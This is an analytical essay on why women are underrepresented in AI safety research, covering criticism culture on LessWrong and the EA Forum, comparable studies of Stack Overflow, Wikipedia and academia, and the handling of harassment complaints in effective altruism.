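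Women might stop posting at higher rates than men because they get harsher comments, or because the same comments affect them more. If critics are harsher to women, they are treating women unfairly and should change. If the comments are the same, even a fair forum would lose more women, and its moderators would have to decide whether those comments are worth the loss.

Critical comments are very unlikely to explain the whole gender gap in alignment research by themselves. Women are about 12% to 15% of LessWrong's census respondents and about 10% of AE Studio's alignment researchers. To go from 15% of readers to 10% of researchers, women would have to continue from reading to research at about 63% of the men's rate. That is plausible, since women at EA London continued at about two-thirds of the men's rate. But to go from half the population to 10% of researchers, women would have to become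 researchers at one-ninth of the men's rate, and most women have never seen the sites where the critical comments appear.

### Too much argument, or the right amount?

In *Of Gender and Rationality* (2009), written soon after he founded LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky listed nine possible reasons for the shortage of women on the site, two of which concern criticism. One is that the site had more disagreement than was useful, and men shrugged off the excess while women found it annoying and left. The other is that it had the right amount of disagreement, or even too little, and female newcomers left anyway.

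He admitted that he was "speculating blindly", but he suggested a response for each case. If the site's members argued too much, they should ask women they trusted whether they were doing anything "characteristically male, irrational, and annoying". If the amount of argument was right, they should survey female newcomers about what put them off, fix whatever had no good justification and soften the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a survey in the 17 years since. The nearest thing is a collection of anonymous accounts from seven women, about 18 pages in total, posted by the LessWrong user daenerys. Some of the accounts took opposing positions.

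Yudkowsky's other explanations included recruitment from mostly male groups, differences in upbringing, innate differences, and the possibility that women were present but less visible because they commented less or chose usernames that didn't sound female. This last possibility makes deterrence hard to measure, because a woman who hides her sex to avoid trouble is counted as a man.

The replies contain some of the earliest testimony about criticism on the site. One person who had read it for about a year but hardly posted said that several people would completely destroy every incorrect comment. This reader understood that the critics were attacking ideas, but thought an outsider would feel attacked from all sides. The jargon and in-jokes were also intimidating, though none of these problems was specific to women.

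A woman in the same thread reported that, contrary to the idea that women face harsher criticism, people on the forums where she felt most at home seemed to make an effort to be nicer to her and other women. When she commented there anonymously, she got more negative and more aggressive replies from both sexes. She wondered whether any name or face would make people nicer. If so, pseudonyms may protect women from prejudice but also remove some ordinary politeness.

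### Alexander and Kuhn

A second debate, in 2014, was more about which topics people discussed than how they criticised each other. It began when the blogger Apophemi explained in an essay why they stayed away from the rationalist community. *Why I'm not on the Rationalist Masterlist*, the LessWrong post that drew attention to the essay, described Apophemi as a feminist who found the community "super cool and interesting" but wasn't comfortable in it. Apophemi argued that when people calmly debate harmful ideas in public, they signal, even if unintentionally, that anyone those ideas would harm is not welcome.

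Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and now writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that the rationalist community was itself a safe space for people who want to follow an argument even when that is socially unacceptable. He doubted that the discussions caused the gender gap. When he was the only man in a yoga class with about thirty women, he didn't conclude that the class was driving men away. He thought men and women grow up with different interests on average.

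Ben Kuhn, in *On inclusivity in Less Wrong* (2014), agreed that the site should protect free discussion but thought Alexander had used an extreme demand to dismiss a moderate one. He argued that LessWrong was not at a Pareto optimum, and so could become more inclusive without giving up free discussion. He cited people who had told him they found the site exclusionary, and women on the Bay Area mailing list who had wanted a group of their own.

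Alexander replied in the comments that Kuhn had promised ways to include more people without silencing anyone, but then mostly listed things he found objectionable, such as genetic explanations of human differences and advice on seduction. He asked what gender balance would be enough for the criticism to stop. He also pointed out that women made up 47% of new medical students despite medicine's notoriously harsh training culture. The two men's positions may have been fairly close in practice, since Alexander already wanted users to downvote political and gender-related threads on LessWrong.

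Alexander was right that Kuhn's essay contains no concrete proposal. His medical example is weaker, because it shows that women will put up with a harsh culture for a well-paid and respected career, whereas someone who posts on a forum in the evenings loses nothing by stopping. *Interesting Bloggy Debate About Inclusivity* (2014), a post on a feminist blog, also pointed out a gap in his yoga comparison. Some women and members of minorities had said clearly that they felt excluded from rationalist communities, but Alexander cited no men who said that about yoga. The post favored having many forums with different rules over changing every site.

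Another commenter, Julia, questioned Kuhn's evidence about the women's group. She had enjoyed attending a women's college, though she hadn't gone there to escape a sexist school, and she thought people could want a space of their own even when nothing was wrong with the main one.

The 2014 dispute is only partly relevant to AI safety. Someone who reads only posts about the internals of neural networks will rarely see debates about genetics or dating, but she will see blunt comments on technical posts.

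### The critique of Athena

In November 2023 Claire Short announced her mentoring programme, Athena, on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Announcing Athena* drew two comments on LessWrong, both welcoming, and more than two dozen on the EA Forum, many about whether the commenters were being too critical.

The argument started when a user checked all four sources Short had cited for the benefits of diversity and concluded that they had very little scientific merit. Much of the thread accepted this. The researcher with five years in the field agreed that the studies were poor but still supported the programme. Another supporter agreed with the critique and upvoted it, but worried about the "bad vibes" when the highest-voted comment on a post like this was critical.

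An anonymous woman replied that such comments would put her off starting a project in the field. She could see from the comments how women might feel excluded from male-dominated spaces. She didn't object to people pointing out weak evidence, but it discouraged her that several people wrote "essays" about how wrong the claims were and challenged Short to bet on her programme's success. She also thought it a little inconsistent to demand peer-reviewed studies in a field that relies so much on forum posts and preprints.

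One critic replied that nobody should suspend normal standards of evidence because a topic feels sensitive. He said forum users welcome long comments full of good evidence on other subjects. He thought people were more afraid of criticising diversity programmes than of proposing them, and counted only two to four users who criticised them publicly. A third participant observed that each side saw itself as the brave minority, and judged that arguing for diversity was somewhat riskier on this forum.

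The woman's comment had a negative score at one point, and she deactivated her account. Another user took that as a sign that programmes like Athena were needed. The woman didn't say why she deactivated her account, so the score may not have been the reason.

Another reader wrote that Athena was exactly what she had been looking for and that she was excited to apply. Still, the case shows that criticism can deter someone without being rude or wrong. This fits Yudkowsky's second possibility, that the criticism is justified and people leave anyway.

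The discouraged woman also objected to the amount of criticism, which would be easier to change than its content. Once one person has shown that four studies are weak, readers learn little more from a second and third long comment on the same theme, but those comments still make the author feel worse. Critics writing separately may not notice this, because each has written only one comment.

### LessWrong's ban on a blunt critic

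In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, imposed a three-year ban on Said Achmiz, a long-standing user known for blunt, sceptical questions. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that he had spent around 100 hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. He said that Achmiz had attracted more complaints than any other user, and that many top authors cited him as a reason for not posting. Achmiz replied that he had not misunderstood anything but disagreed with the moderators about what the rules should be.

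In the discussion under *Banning Said Achmiz*, a former reader who had commented only very occasionally remembered being afraid of Achmiz. The reader had left mainly because the site's concepts took so much effort to learn, and attributed "maybe 1/8" of the decision to Achmiz. After the ban, the reader was more likely to try again. Someone in another community had encouraged the reader to post this account, and had also offered $5 to anyone there who would post a comment opposing the ban, in an attempt to get both sides.

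Several users defended Achmiz as one of the few willing to challenge popular posts that made little sense. One said that Achmiz had spoken for a larger, quieter group, and that criticising bad posts would now be harder because critics might be made the next example. Another user deactivated their account in protest. Months later, in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), a friend of his argued that his questions showed people that they didn't understand their own ideas as well as they thought.

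The users also disagreed about whether the site rewards criticism, which is the first step of the deterrence argument. One called criticism "a pretty thankless job" because readers forget a correct criticism along with the post, while a critic's embarrassing mistake stays up for everyone to see. This user predicted that banning people like Achmiz would reduce the amount of criticism without improving its quality. Habryka disagreed, saying he wrote plenty of criticism himself and would comment more if he didn't have to deal with threads like the ones Achmiz got into. Another frequent critic said he got enough recognition for his comments and the ban would barely affect him.

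Both predictions could be true, each for different people. One could test this by comparing the number of critical comments, and of people writing them, in the year before the ban and the year after. More than a year has passed since the ban, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

One participant asked whether places known for intellectual progress generally have harsh cultures. Another answered that they clearly don't, and that people who think honesty requires contempt lack the skill to separate the two. Neither offered data. It seems right that a critic can usually make the same point politely, but careful wording takes time, and a volunteer who has to spend an hour on it may decide not to comment. Losing that criticism is harmful, particularly in AI safety, where forum comments serve partly as peer review and a mistaken result can mislead people who build on it.

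The ban provides little evidence about women, because the former reader didn't mention their sex and Habryka's complaint figures aren't broken down by gender. It supports the claim that harsh criticism makes some newcomers stop participating, but doesn't show whether such criticism affects women more.

It is also unclear how often new posts get harsh replies. In another argument about moderation, one user said that comments almost never get downvoted and that most posts get few comments. If so, newcomers are ignored more often than attacked, and being ignored may put off just as many of them. LessWrong could easily count how many first posts get no reply, a friendly reply or a hostile one.

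### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Researchers have studied gender and criticism most closely on larger sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions. As on LessWrong, users vote on what others write and build up a public score. *Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task* (2024) reports that women have consistently been under 10% of Stack Overflow's participants.

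In 2019 Stack Overflow asked nearly 80,000 users what they would most like to change about the site. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that the words most associated with men's answers included "complex" and "algorithm", while those associated with women's included "condescending" and "rude". Earlier interviews and surveys reviewed in the paper found that women faced several more barriers than men. Common barriers included fear of negative feedback, low confidence in their programming and the competitive atmosphere. Like the EA surveys, this evidence gives little information about women who had already left.

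*Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) used behavioural data to split the gap between men's and women's success on the site into a part explained by differences in activity and a part that wasn't. Activity explained about 89% of the gap, mainly because men wrote more answers. The remaining 11% might reflect different treatment of women.

The 89% would include any deterrent effect, since a woman who stops answering because she expects a hostile reply is counted as less active. The calculation therefore can't show that treatment hardly matters. The researchers suggest that the size and negativity of the community may discourage women from answering.

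The points system also mattered. Women asked more questions than men, and an upvote on an answer earned twice as many points as an upvote on a question until Stack Overflow made the two equal in 2019. On LessWrong, karma determines how much a user's vote counts, but no published study has established whether women's contributions there are of kinds that earn less karma.

These studies infer gender at least in part from names or usernames, so they miss women who use neutral ones. They also cover a site where most questions have a working answer. People can usually settle a question about code by running the code, but they can argue about an alignment proposal for months.

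On Wikipedia, rejection usually takes the form of a revert, in which one editor undoes another's change. *Don't bite the newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) analysed 400,000 revisions and found that reverts strongly discouraged the editors whose work was undone, especially newcomers reverted by much more experienced editors. It also found that Wikipedia gained more good work from reverts than it lost by driving people away.

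The evidence on Wikipedia reverts is the best available for both sides of the LessWrong argument. Correcting mistakes can be worthwhile overall even when it drives some contributors away, but newcomers need more care. The balance could be different on LessWrong, because a revert takes one click, while a critical comment takes effort to write and gives reasons.

*WP:Clubhouse?* (Lam, Uduwage, Dong and colleagues, 2011) found that women were 16% of the editors who joined the English Wikipedia in 2009 and stated their gender. They made only 9% of that group's edits, or about half as many per woman as per man. Deterrence could explain this gap, but so could less spare time or less interest.

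### Economics seminars and peer review

Dupas, Modestino, Niederle and colleagues (2021), in *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars*, had observers record the questions asked at hundreds of research seminars and job talks, mostly in leading economics departments. Women presenting received about 12% more questions than men, and the questions were more likely to be patronising or hostile. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for institution, seminar series and research topic.

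This is good evidence that women sometimes get harsher criticism, at least in person and in economics. It may apply less to forums, where readers often see only a username. The observers who judged which questions were hostile also knew the speaker's sex, which could have biased them. The number of questions doesn't depend on that judgement, but extra questions can be a sign of interest. The study didn't track whether any of the women gave fewer talks afterwards.

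Research on peer review has found less evidence of harsher treatment of women. *Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined records from 145 journals in many fields, covering about 1.7 million authors, and found that referees and editors treated papers by women slightly more favourably than papers by men.

*Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna, Funk and colleagues, 2020) examines submissions to four leading journals. Male and female referees gave women's papers similar assessments relative to men's. But women's papers later received about 25% more citations than men's papers with similar referee scores, which suggests that referees of both sexes held women to a higher standard. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, so this conclusion depends on whether people cite men's and women's papers for the same reasons.

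Silbiger and Stubler (2019) surveyed 1,106 scientists from 46 countries about the effects of unprofessional reviews, such as those containing personal attacks. More than half had received at least one, and this was common among both men and women. Members of underrepresented groups were more likely to say that the reviews had harmed their confidence, productivity and careers. The sample was voluntary and the harm self-reported, but of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether the same criticism affects women more than men, and its results suggest that it does.

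None of these results apply directly to AI safety. On the forums, it seems more likely that women react more strongly to the same comments than that they receive harsher ones, because pseudonyms hide the sex of many authors from their critics.

### Who reviews AI safety work

Even fair criticism may deter women from taking part in AI safety if most of the critics are men. A study of Stack Overflow cited in *Understanding and Addressing Gender Bias in Expert Finding Task* suggests that women take part more in threads where other women are already present.

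No public record shows the gender of the people who review AI safety work. Since 2019, LessWrong has held a yearly review in which users nominate, assess and vote on posts that are at least a year old. There doesn't seem to be a published gender breakdown of these reviewers, who post under usernames, or of the Alignment Forum members who decide which posts to promote. The closest available figure is for MATS's mentors, among whom men outnumber women 12 to 1.

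If 12% of LessWrong commenters are women, and three commenters picked at random respond to a post, all three will be men about 68% of the time. Results from economics journals suggest that adding female reviewers would not change the verdicts much, but it might change who submits.

### Changing the rules

**Separate votes.** LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers rate a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, so a newcomer who makes a useful but mistaken comment can collect disagreement without losing karma. This didn't work as intended in the Athena thread. One user complained that the discouraged woman's comment had a negative score although it broke no rules. Someone who had downvoted it said he thought she had argued against presenting good evidence, which he considered a fault of quality. Separate votes help only if voters agree on what each vote is for. Neither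 site seems to have tested whether newcomers stay longer with separate votes.

LessWrong has let authors moderate comments on their own posts since *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). An author can ask for gentle comments and delete those that aren't. Critics object that authors have a conflict of interest, because the comment they most want to delete may be the one that shows they are wrong. The tools also don't protect people who comment on someone else's post, which is how many newcomers start.

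The same announcement described a plan for private comments that only the author could see. People with friends in the field can already get private feedback by sending them a draft, so their worst mistakes never become public, while a newcomer without contacts gets her first criticism in public. The drawback of private comments is that other readers don't learn about the error. A critic could write privately first and comment publicly if the author doesn't fix the problem, although this would be more work.

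Some of the advice from 2009 is easy to follow. One commenter on *Of Gender and Rationality* preferred "Have you thought of X?" to "Clearly you haven't paid any attention to X". Another, who taught the board game Go, never told a pupil "your move was bad", but said that Black's move was bad, as if they were discussing someone else's game. Both habits keep the criticism intact, so they partly answer Alexander's complaint that he had seen no proposal for including more people without silencing anyone.

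In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), the moderators asked how familiar people should be with existing discussions of AI before they join comment threads about it. A higher bar means fewer weak posts are harshly criticized in public, but more newcomers start with a rejection. In *Issue with AI alignment*, someone LessWrong had turned away wondered how many other people with unusual views had also been rejected. Because moderators publish rejected posts without usernames, outsiders can count the rejections but can't tell whether women get more of them.

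Welcoming newcomers has the best evidence. In a controlled experiment, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) found that new Wikipedia editors invited to the Teahouse, a help forum for newcomers, were more likely to stay than those who weren't invited. The effect appeared among both active and less active newcomers, but we can't tell from this whether women benefited more than men.

LessWrong users have made similar suggestions. In 2009, one proposed a welcome page linking to posts on how to take criticism, though the proposal did not mention gender. In a comment on the announcement of Achmiz's ban, another described looking for posts with no comments, then telling the author what was good about the post and asking about something they found confusing.

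LessWrong could test whether a welcome makes newcomers more likely to post again by having volunteers welcome a randomly chosen half of first-time posters. If 30% of newcomers normally post again within three months, the trial would need about 700 newcomers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 37%. With women at 12% of newcomers, each half would include only about 84 women, too few to show whether the welcome helped women more than men. Running the same trial on the EA Forum and pooling the results would help, but both sites would have to ask new users for their gender.

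Comparing LessWrong's census results before and after each rule change gives weaker evidence than a trial would. According to a comment on Yudkowsky's post, women were 3% of respondents to the site's 2009 survey and 8.4% in 2011. In the 2024 census, 8.4% gave their birth sex as female. The moderators changed the rules several times between 2011 and 2024, and the share was no higher at the end of that period. But different people answered each time, the wording of the question may have changed, and the share might have fallen without the new rules.

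## Harassment, public disputes and how complaints are handled

People disagree about how common sexual harassment is in these communities and how to respond fairly to complaints. Nearly all the public evidence comes from effective altruism (EA) and from the San Francisco Bay Area, where EAs, rationalists and AI researchers often share houses and go to the same parties. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how common harassment is in AI safety alone.

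### A post withdrawn after a day or two

In November 2022 a San Francisco woman published a post called "Women and Effective Altruism" on the EA Forum under her own name. She argued that the movement's culture was hostile to women and that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities. According to TIME, one commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another judged it "net-negative for solving the problem".

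She withdrew it after a day or two, explaining that she had wanted to prompt action from within the community and had realised this would not happen. The replies felt like a mob to her. Some people treated the problem as normal for any community, some dismissed it as minor, and others attacked her. She had a full-time job and no time to answer them, and she felt increasingly unsafe because she had not posted anonymously.

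One reader objected that deleting the post also removed thoughtful comments that many people had spent time on, and would have preferred to blank out the text and leave the discussion up. That would also have left the hostile replies visible. Many of the comments survived on a mirror site and on the commenters' profile pages. Some people suspected censorship because the old link showed only a message that they didn't have access. The forum's developers soon changed the message to explain that authors usually delete such posts themselves.

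The author later described the post as heavily downvoted, but an archived copy showed a net score of 64 from more than 200 votes. If there were exactly 200 votes, each worth one point, the post received 132 upvotes and 68 downvotes. That many downvotes and a run of hostile comments can easily make an author feel unwelcome, even if most voters agreed with her.

### TIME's report

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The reporter interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the most desirable jobs. One woman, who was starting a career in AI research in 2018, said that a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, had defended sexual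 relationships between older men and very young women as a way to pass on knowledge.

The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which handles complaints in the effective altruism (EA) movement, replied that the article misrepresented its work. It said it had already acted on some of the incidents, for example by banning the accused. In other cases it had offered help and received no answer, or had not known about the incident. The team's longest-serving member told TIME that she received roughly 20 complaints a year, from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was responsible, saying it was hard to separate an EA problem from a Bay Area one.

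The article also described a San Francisco group house where about a third of the residents were EAs. Two women accused the male co-leader of sexual misconduct. He denied both accusations and said one of the women was using them to keep control of the house. One resident reasoned in a shared document that if 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, there was a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had. The arithmetic works for about 31 housemates ($1 - 0.99^{31} = 0.27$ and $1 - 0.9^{31} = 0.96$), but it doesn't account for two women having accused a particular man.

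Suppose 5% of men have committed an assault, and that half of those men but only 1% of the others ever face an accusation. The chance that an accused man did it is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%.$$

These figures are invented, but they show why an accusation can justify precautions, such as asking someone to move out for a while, without amounting to proof.

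### A trustee's conduct

One of the women told TIME that an influential man in EA had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to find that he expected her to stay at his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her there. Later that month Zabel, Beckstead and the other trustees of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed CEA, disclosed that the man had been a trustee and had resigned.

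The incident was more than five years old, and the woman had reported it to CEA's contact person in 2021. The contact person spoke to the man and several of his colleagues. He apologised and the woman said she felt relieved, but this did not protect others he might approach. The contact person did not inform the full board until after the article appeared. Asked in the comments whether anyone would have investigated him without the article, the contact person said she hoped she would have recognised that there was more to do, but possibly not.

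Effective Ventures UK and its American counterpart then hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. In early 2024 Effective Ventures published the boards' conclusion that the man had, on multiple occasions, expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several were upset by it. The boards also found that some of these incidents came after the contact person had told him his behaviour was inappropriate, and that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. He accepted the overall picture as broadly accurate and said he deeply regretted his actions, but he was confused by the finding about repeated contact.

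The boards also concluded that the community health team had made important, though unintentional, mistakes. The contact person was a friend of the man, and the team had no rule for passing such a case to a colleague or for telling the board. The boards ordered policies on both but disciplined nobody on the team.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, reached a milder conclusion. Its *Charity Inquiry* describes an "isolated serious incident" and reports no wider issues of a similar nature within the charity. It presumably treats one man's conduct towards several women as a single incident. The finding covers only the charity, so it is weak evidence about the movement's parties and shared houses.

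### "A sociological AI safety problem"

Later in 2023 an AI researcher whom TIME had interviewed published a long post on the EA Forum, under the pseudonym Lucretia, about sexual abuse in Silicon Valley. She alleged that people in a branch of AI safety had mixed with the "pickup artist" scene, whose members share techniques for getting women to sleep with them, and that a Silicon Valley AI community had retaliated when she reported harm. She believed this had needlessly held back her career in alignment research.

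Lucretia argued that sexual predators in the tech industry could be a "sociological AI safety problem", partly because women who feel unsafe leave and the field loses their work. This is plausible, and her own case partly illustrates it, though she left only the city and found a safer AI research community elsewhere. She also feared that men who play down women's suffering might bring the same attitude to ethical decisions about AI systems. This is much more speculative, and she offers no evidence of it.

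She advised women to be very careful around shared houses where a few men control the lease, and to check men's reputations with other women. She suggested that women may be safer at companies with human resources departments. She wrote that the men who abuse women in these circles often target immigrants worried about their visas, newcomers and others without a strong social network.

### How common is it?

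The most direct comparison comes from a 2018 survey of readers of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog. The survey asked women whether anyone had ever sexually harassed them, and the table compares the results with figures from other fields.

| Group | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women in EA, 2018 blog survey | Ever harassed at work | 18% |
| Other women, same survey | Ever harassed at work | 20% |
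| Women in EA, 2018 blog survey | Ever harassed outside work | 57% |
| Other women, same survey | Ever harassed outside work | 61% |
| Field scientists, 2013 | Any gender-based harassment during fieldwork | 64% |
| Field scientists, 2013 | Unwanted physical contact during fieldwork | 20% |
| EA members, 2021 | Sexual misconduct cases handled by CEA in a year | 0.03–0.13% |
| Harvard, Stanford and MIT | Disclosures to the university in a year | 0.6–2% |

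The blog survey is mild evidence that women in EA have not experienced more harassment than similar women elsewhere. But it covered harassment over their whole lives, including before they joined EA, and would have missed women who had left. The person who ran it doubted that the results supported any conclusion.

The fieldwork figures come from an online survey of more than 650 scientists, about half of them anthropologists, reported in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard professor Katie Hinde links harassment to academia's "leaky pipeline"* (2014). The survey counted remarks about sex, physical appearance or differences in intelligence between men and women as harassment. A narrower definition would give a lower rate in the same group. People who had been harassed may also have been more willing to respond.

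An EA Forum user calculated the last two rows of the table in 2026 and concluded that the evidence didn't show EA to be unusually bad. CEA handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the user judged that 3 to 6 of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. Dividing those 3 to 6 cases by a membership of 4,700 to 10,000 gives the rate in the table.

The rate of reports depends on both how many people experience misconduct and how many of them report it. If 5% of members experience misconduct in a year and 2% of those report it, the rate is 0.1%, the same as if 1% experience it and 10% of those report it. A woman who had been to about ten EA conferences replied that men had made advances to her at more than half of them, but at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She had reported none of these incidents, partly because she wasn't sure what EA's rules allowed. The forum user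 acknowledged a similar problem with the figures for Durham University, which rose to or near the top of British rankings for reported sexual assaults after it made reporting easier.

Open calls for testimony are harder still to turn into a rate. *EA, Rationality, Sexual Assault, and Liability* gives one person's tally of 30 incidents for which an EA organisation might be legally liable. The author calls the figure speculative, and CEA's team disputed that the work was connected to EA. Even if all 30 happened as described, the tally doesn't show how many people could have had such an experience but didn't. The same women may also appear in several collections, as Lucretia does in TIME's. Testimony can establish that something happened, and how, but it can give only a minimum number of cases.

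Researchers could get a better figure by asking women in AI safety and in a neighbouring field the same questions about specific behaviour over the same period. The survey would need about 290 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%. On the earlier estimates, the field employs between 210 and 310 women, so the survey would also have to include course participants, fellowship applicants and women who had left.

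The harassment survey that Moss announced closed on 1 January 2024. According to the Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts, it took 5 to 30 minutes and was open to anyone with the link. If its results ever become public, they may overstate the rate of harassment, because people with something to report had more reason to respond.

Men in the field may underestimate harassment because they rarely see it. Two researchers surveyed women in Silicon Valley about sexism, and one of them found that most men she spoke to seemed shocked that unwanted advances happened at all (Fortune, 2016).

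### Shared houses, few employers

The women who spoke to TIME blamed a culture in which people work together, live together and date each other, and in which men control most careers. In a field with a dozen possible employers, rejecting or reporting a senior man can do a woman much more harm than it would in a large industry. One woman who had spent seven years in a male-dominated part of EA wrote that she often couldn't tell whether a man who invited her to coffee wanted to discuss research or ask her out.

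Several of the women also blamed polyamory, saying men used it to press younger women into relationships. But many people, including women, happily choose such relationships, and nobody has compared harassment rates between polyamorous and monogamous groups. The case against mixing housing with job interviews is stronger, because an employer can pay for a hotel instead.

### What organisations can do, and the objections

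**Contact people.** In *Contact people for the EA community*, Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) invite anyone who has had an uncomfortable experience to contact them through a form, anonymously if they wish. *My experience with the Community Health team* is a favourable account by someone who contacted the team in 2021, after attending their first EA conference at 21. The contact person in the trustee's case has since said that more staff now check each other's decisions on important cases. The Community Health team does not run admissions to EA conferences, though it sometimes asks organisers to refuse people who have caused problems, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

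Confidentiality creates a conflict between protecting the woman who complains and being fair to the accused. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) describes trying to do both when handling complaints. The contact person preferred to impose restrictions as privately as possible, to limit the damage to a man's reputation if a complaint was unfounded. One critic replied that a team should use immense restraint if it acts at all on accusations the accused hasn't heard, because he can't answer them. Privacy can also harm women, who may go on working with a man without knowing that others have complained.

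**Codes of conduct.** Clear rules would have helped the woman who wasn't sure whether to report advances at conferences, and she credited CEA's team with clarifying them. But a rule against "unwanted advances" is too vague, because a man may not know an advance is unwanted until he makes it. Discussing the trustee's case on the Effective Ventures post, one commenter suggested judging such cases by what the man could have predicted, with extra caution in professional settings or where he has more power. The commenter also suggested acting on repeated complaints.

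A code also does little if staff don't apply it. In early 2026 a former CEA employee wrote that a colleague had, without her consent, circulated a document describing her rape, which had happened outside work. The document reached the chief executive and other managers in November 2024, and she said nobody took steps to protect her for about nine months. CEA already had an anti-harassment policy. The chief executive apologised publicly and said that the document was mainly a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had concentrated on handling it confidentially.

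CEA asked outside lawyers to assess an employee's complaint against a colleague, but its own legal team did the interviews. The lawyers found that the colleague had harassed her. CEA ordered the two to have no contact but expected them to keep working in the same office, and she resigned. After she appealed, an investigator appointed by the board found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague then left, and CEA agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause.

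She couldn't tell whether the second investigation or her plan to write publicly had changed CEA's response. In the trustee's case too, the full investigation came only after press coverage. An organisation could remove the need for publicity by deciding in advance which complaints go to an outside investigator, although this costs money and may be excessive for a single clumsy remark.

Outside investigations also have limits. The law firm in the trustee's case interviewed women the contact person already knew about, so it could have missed others. Only the boards and their legal teams saw the full report, and interviewees had no chance to respond to it. The boards did this to protect the women's anonymity, and advised readers to give their conclusions less weight than if they had published the evidence.

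**Event bans.** The boards barred the former trustee from their activities for two years, until February 2025, and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning. He would then need permission to attend overnight events. Some who knew him thought he had been socially clumsy rather than predatory, and one of them considered two years a long time. Others found commenters' defense of him insulting to the women. Colleagues' good impressions of him are weak evidence, because a man who behaves badly towards 5 of 100 women can still have the other 95 truthfully vouch for him.

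Bans do not apply at private parties, and each organisation that leaves Effective Ventures can set its own policy. Strong public reactions may also deter some women. An anonymous woman commented on the statement by Zabel and colleagues that the response to the former trustee had become abusive, and that it made her feel unsafe and might lead her to leave EA.

**Rules on relationships.** The boards found that the former trustee had withdrawn from at least one professional decision because of a personal interest, but had not consistently acknowledged other possible conflicts. A rule could require grantmakers to disclose any romantic interest in an applicant to one designated person and hand the decision to someone else. This would be less intrusive than banning relationships in a field where many colleagues are already partners. But even private disclosure reveals something about the applicant,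 who may not know of the interest or return it. If the funder refused to consider her application, she would lose her chance at the grant because of his feelings.

Lucretia proposed a fund to pay for victims' recovery and legal costs, since a lawsuit in the United States can cost up to about $250,000. The fund would help women who cannot afford a lawyer, but its managers would have to decide which claims to support before any court had heard the accused. They would also need to be independent of the employers and donors whom the women might sue.

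## Arguments for and against trying to change participation

People want more women in AI safety research for different reasons, and each reason supports different measures. Suppose a programme brings ten excellent female engineers into interpretability research. Someone who worries about wasted talent should be pleased. Someone who hoped for new ideas about what alignment means may see no change, because the ten women had the same training as everyone else in the field. Someone who thinks the people affected by AI should help decide which risks matter will point out that interpretability researchers don't make that decision.

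### "We need everyone we can get"

A commenter on *Announcing Athena* argued that if gender keeps capable people out of the field, the field loses their work. The commenter offered this as a simpler case for Athena, a mentoring programme, than the one its founder, Claire Short, had made. The loss matters even to someone who doesn't value diversity for its own sake and doubts that diverse teams do better research. Another commenter supported Athena for this reason, despite expecting gender diversity to have little effect on research ideas.

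The argument works only if the field has useful work that is not getting done because there are too few capable people, if something other than ability or free choice is keeping some capable women out, and if the field can fix that at a reasonable cost.

The woman with five years in AI safety described one way the field can lose people for reasons unrelated to ability. For a while, she wrote, it felt as if every senior researcher she asked for mentorship tried to date her instead, then avoided her when she turned him down. She said most of these men were respectful and the harm came from how often it happened. It had "serious career consequences" for her, although each man may have thought he had done nothing wrong.

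One objection is that the field is short of places, not people. MATS made offers to only about one in 18 applicants in summer 2026, so it already turns away many who might do good work. But a larger pool still helps, because the same places go to stronger people. If ability follows a bell curve, the best fraction $p$ of applicants score on average

$$\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}$$

standard deviations above the mean of all applicants, where $z_p$ is the cut-off score and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. That summer 430 women and 918 men gave their gender, and 106 of them met the mentors' standard. The best 106 of those 1,348 people would average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If as many women as men had applied, the best 106 of 1,836 would average 2.00.

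That is a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations per fellow, assuming the extra women are as able as the current applicants and MATS ranks everyone perfectly. If its scores correlated at 0.5 with true ability, the gain would be half as large. With unlimited places, about 34 more women would have met the standard, so the talent argument is much stronger if funders will pay for growth.

A critic in the Athena thread questioned whether male-dominated workplaces exclude women. He quoted a 2003 audit of computer science hiring at American and Canadian universities, in which women with new doctorates received 0.55 job offers per application and men 0.19. He concluded that academic hiring in computer science is either even-handed or favours women. Another commenter replied that the review he relied on had examined six kinds of bias and found parity in three, an advantage for women in one and for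 men in two. The commenter added that hiring data leave out sexual harassment.

The same audit found that the women applied for six jobs each and the men for 25. That works out at roughly three offers per woman and five per man. As at MATS, women did well once they applied, and the gap was in applications. The audit doesn't show why women applied for fewer jobs, which someone making the talent argument needs to know.

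The argument also gives women no special priority. If outreach to engineers in Lagos or mid-career security specialists would bring in more capable researchers per dollar than outreach to women, the argument favors spending the money on those groups.

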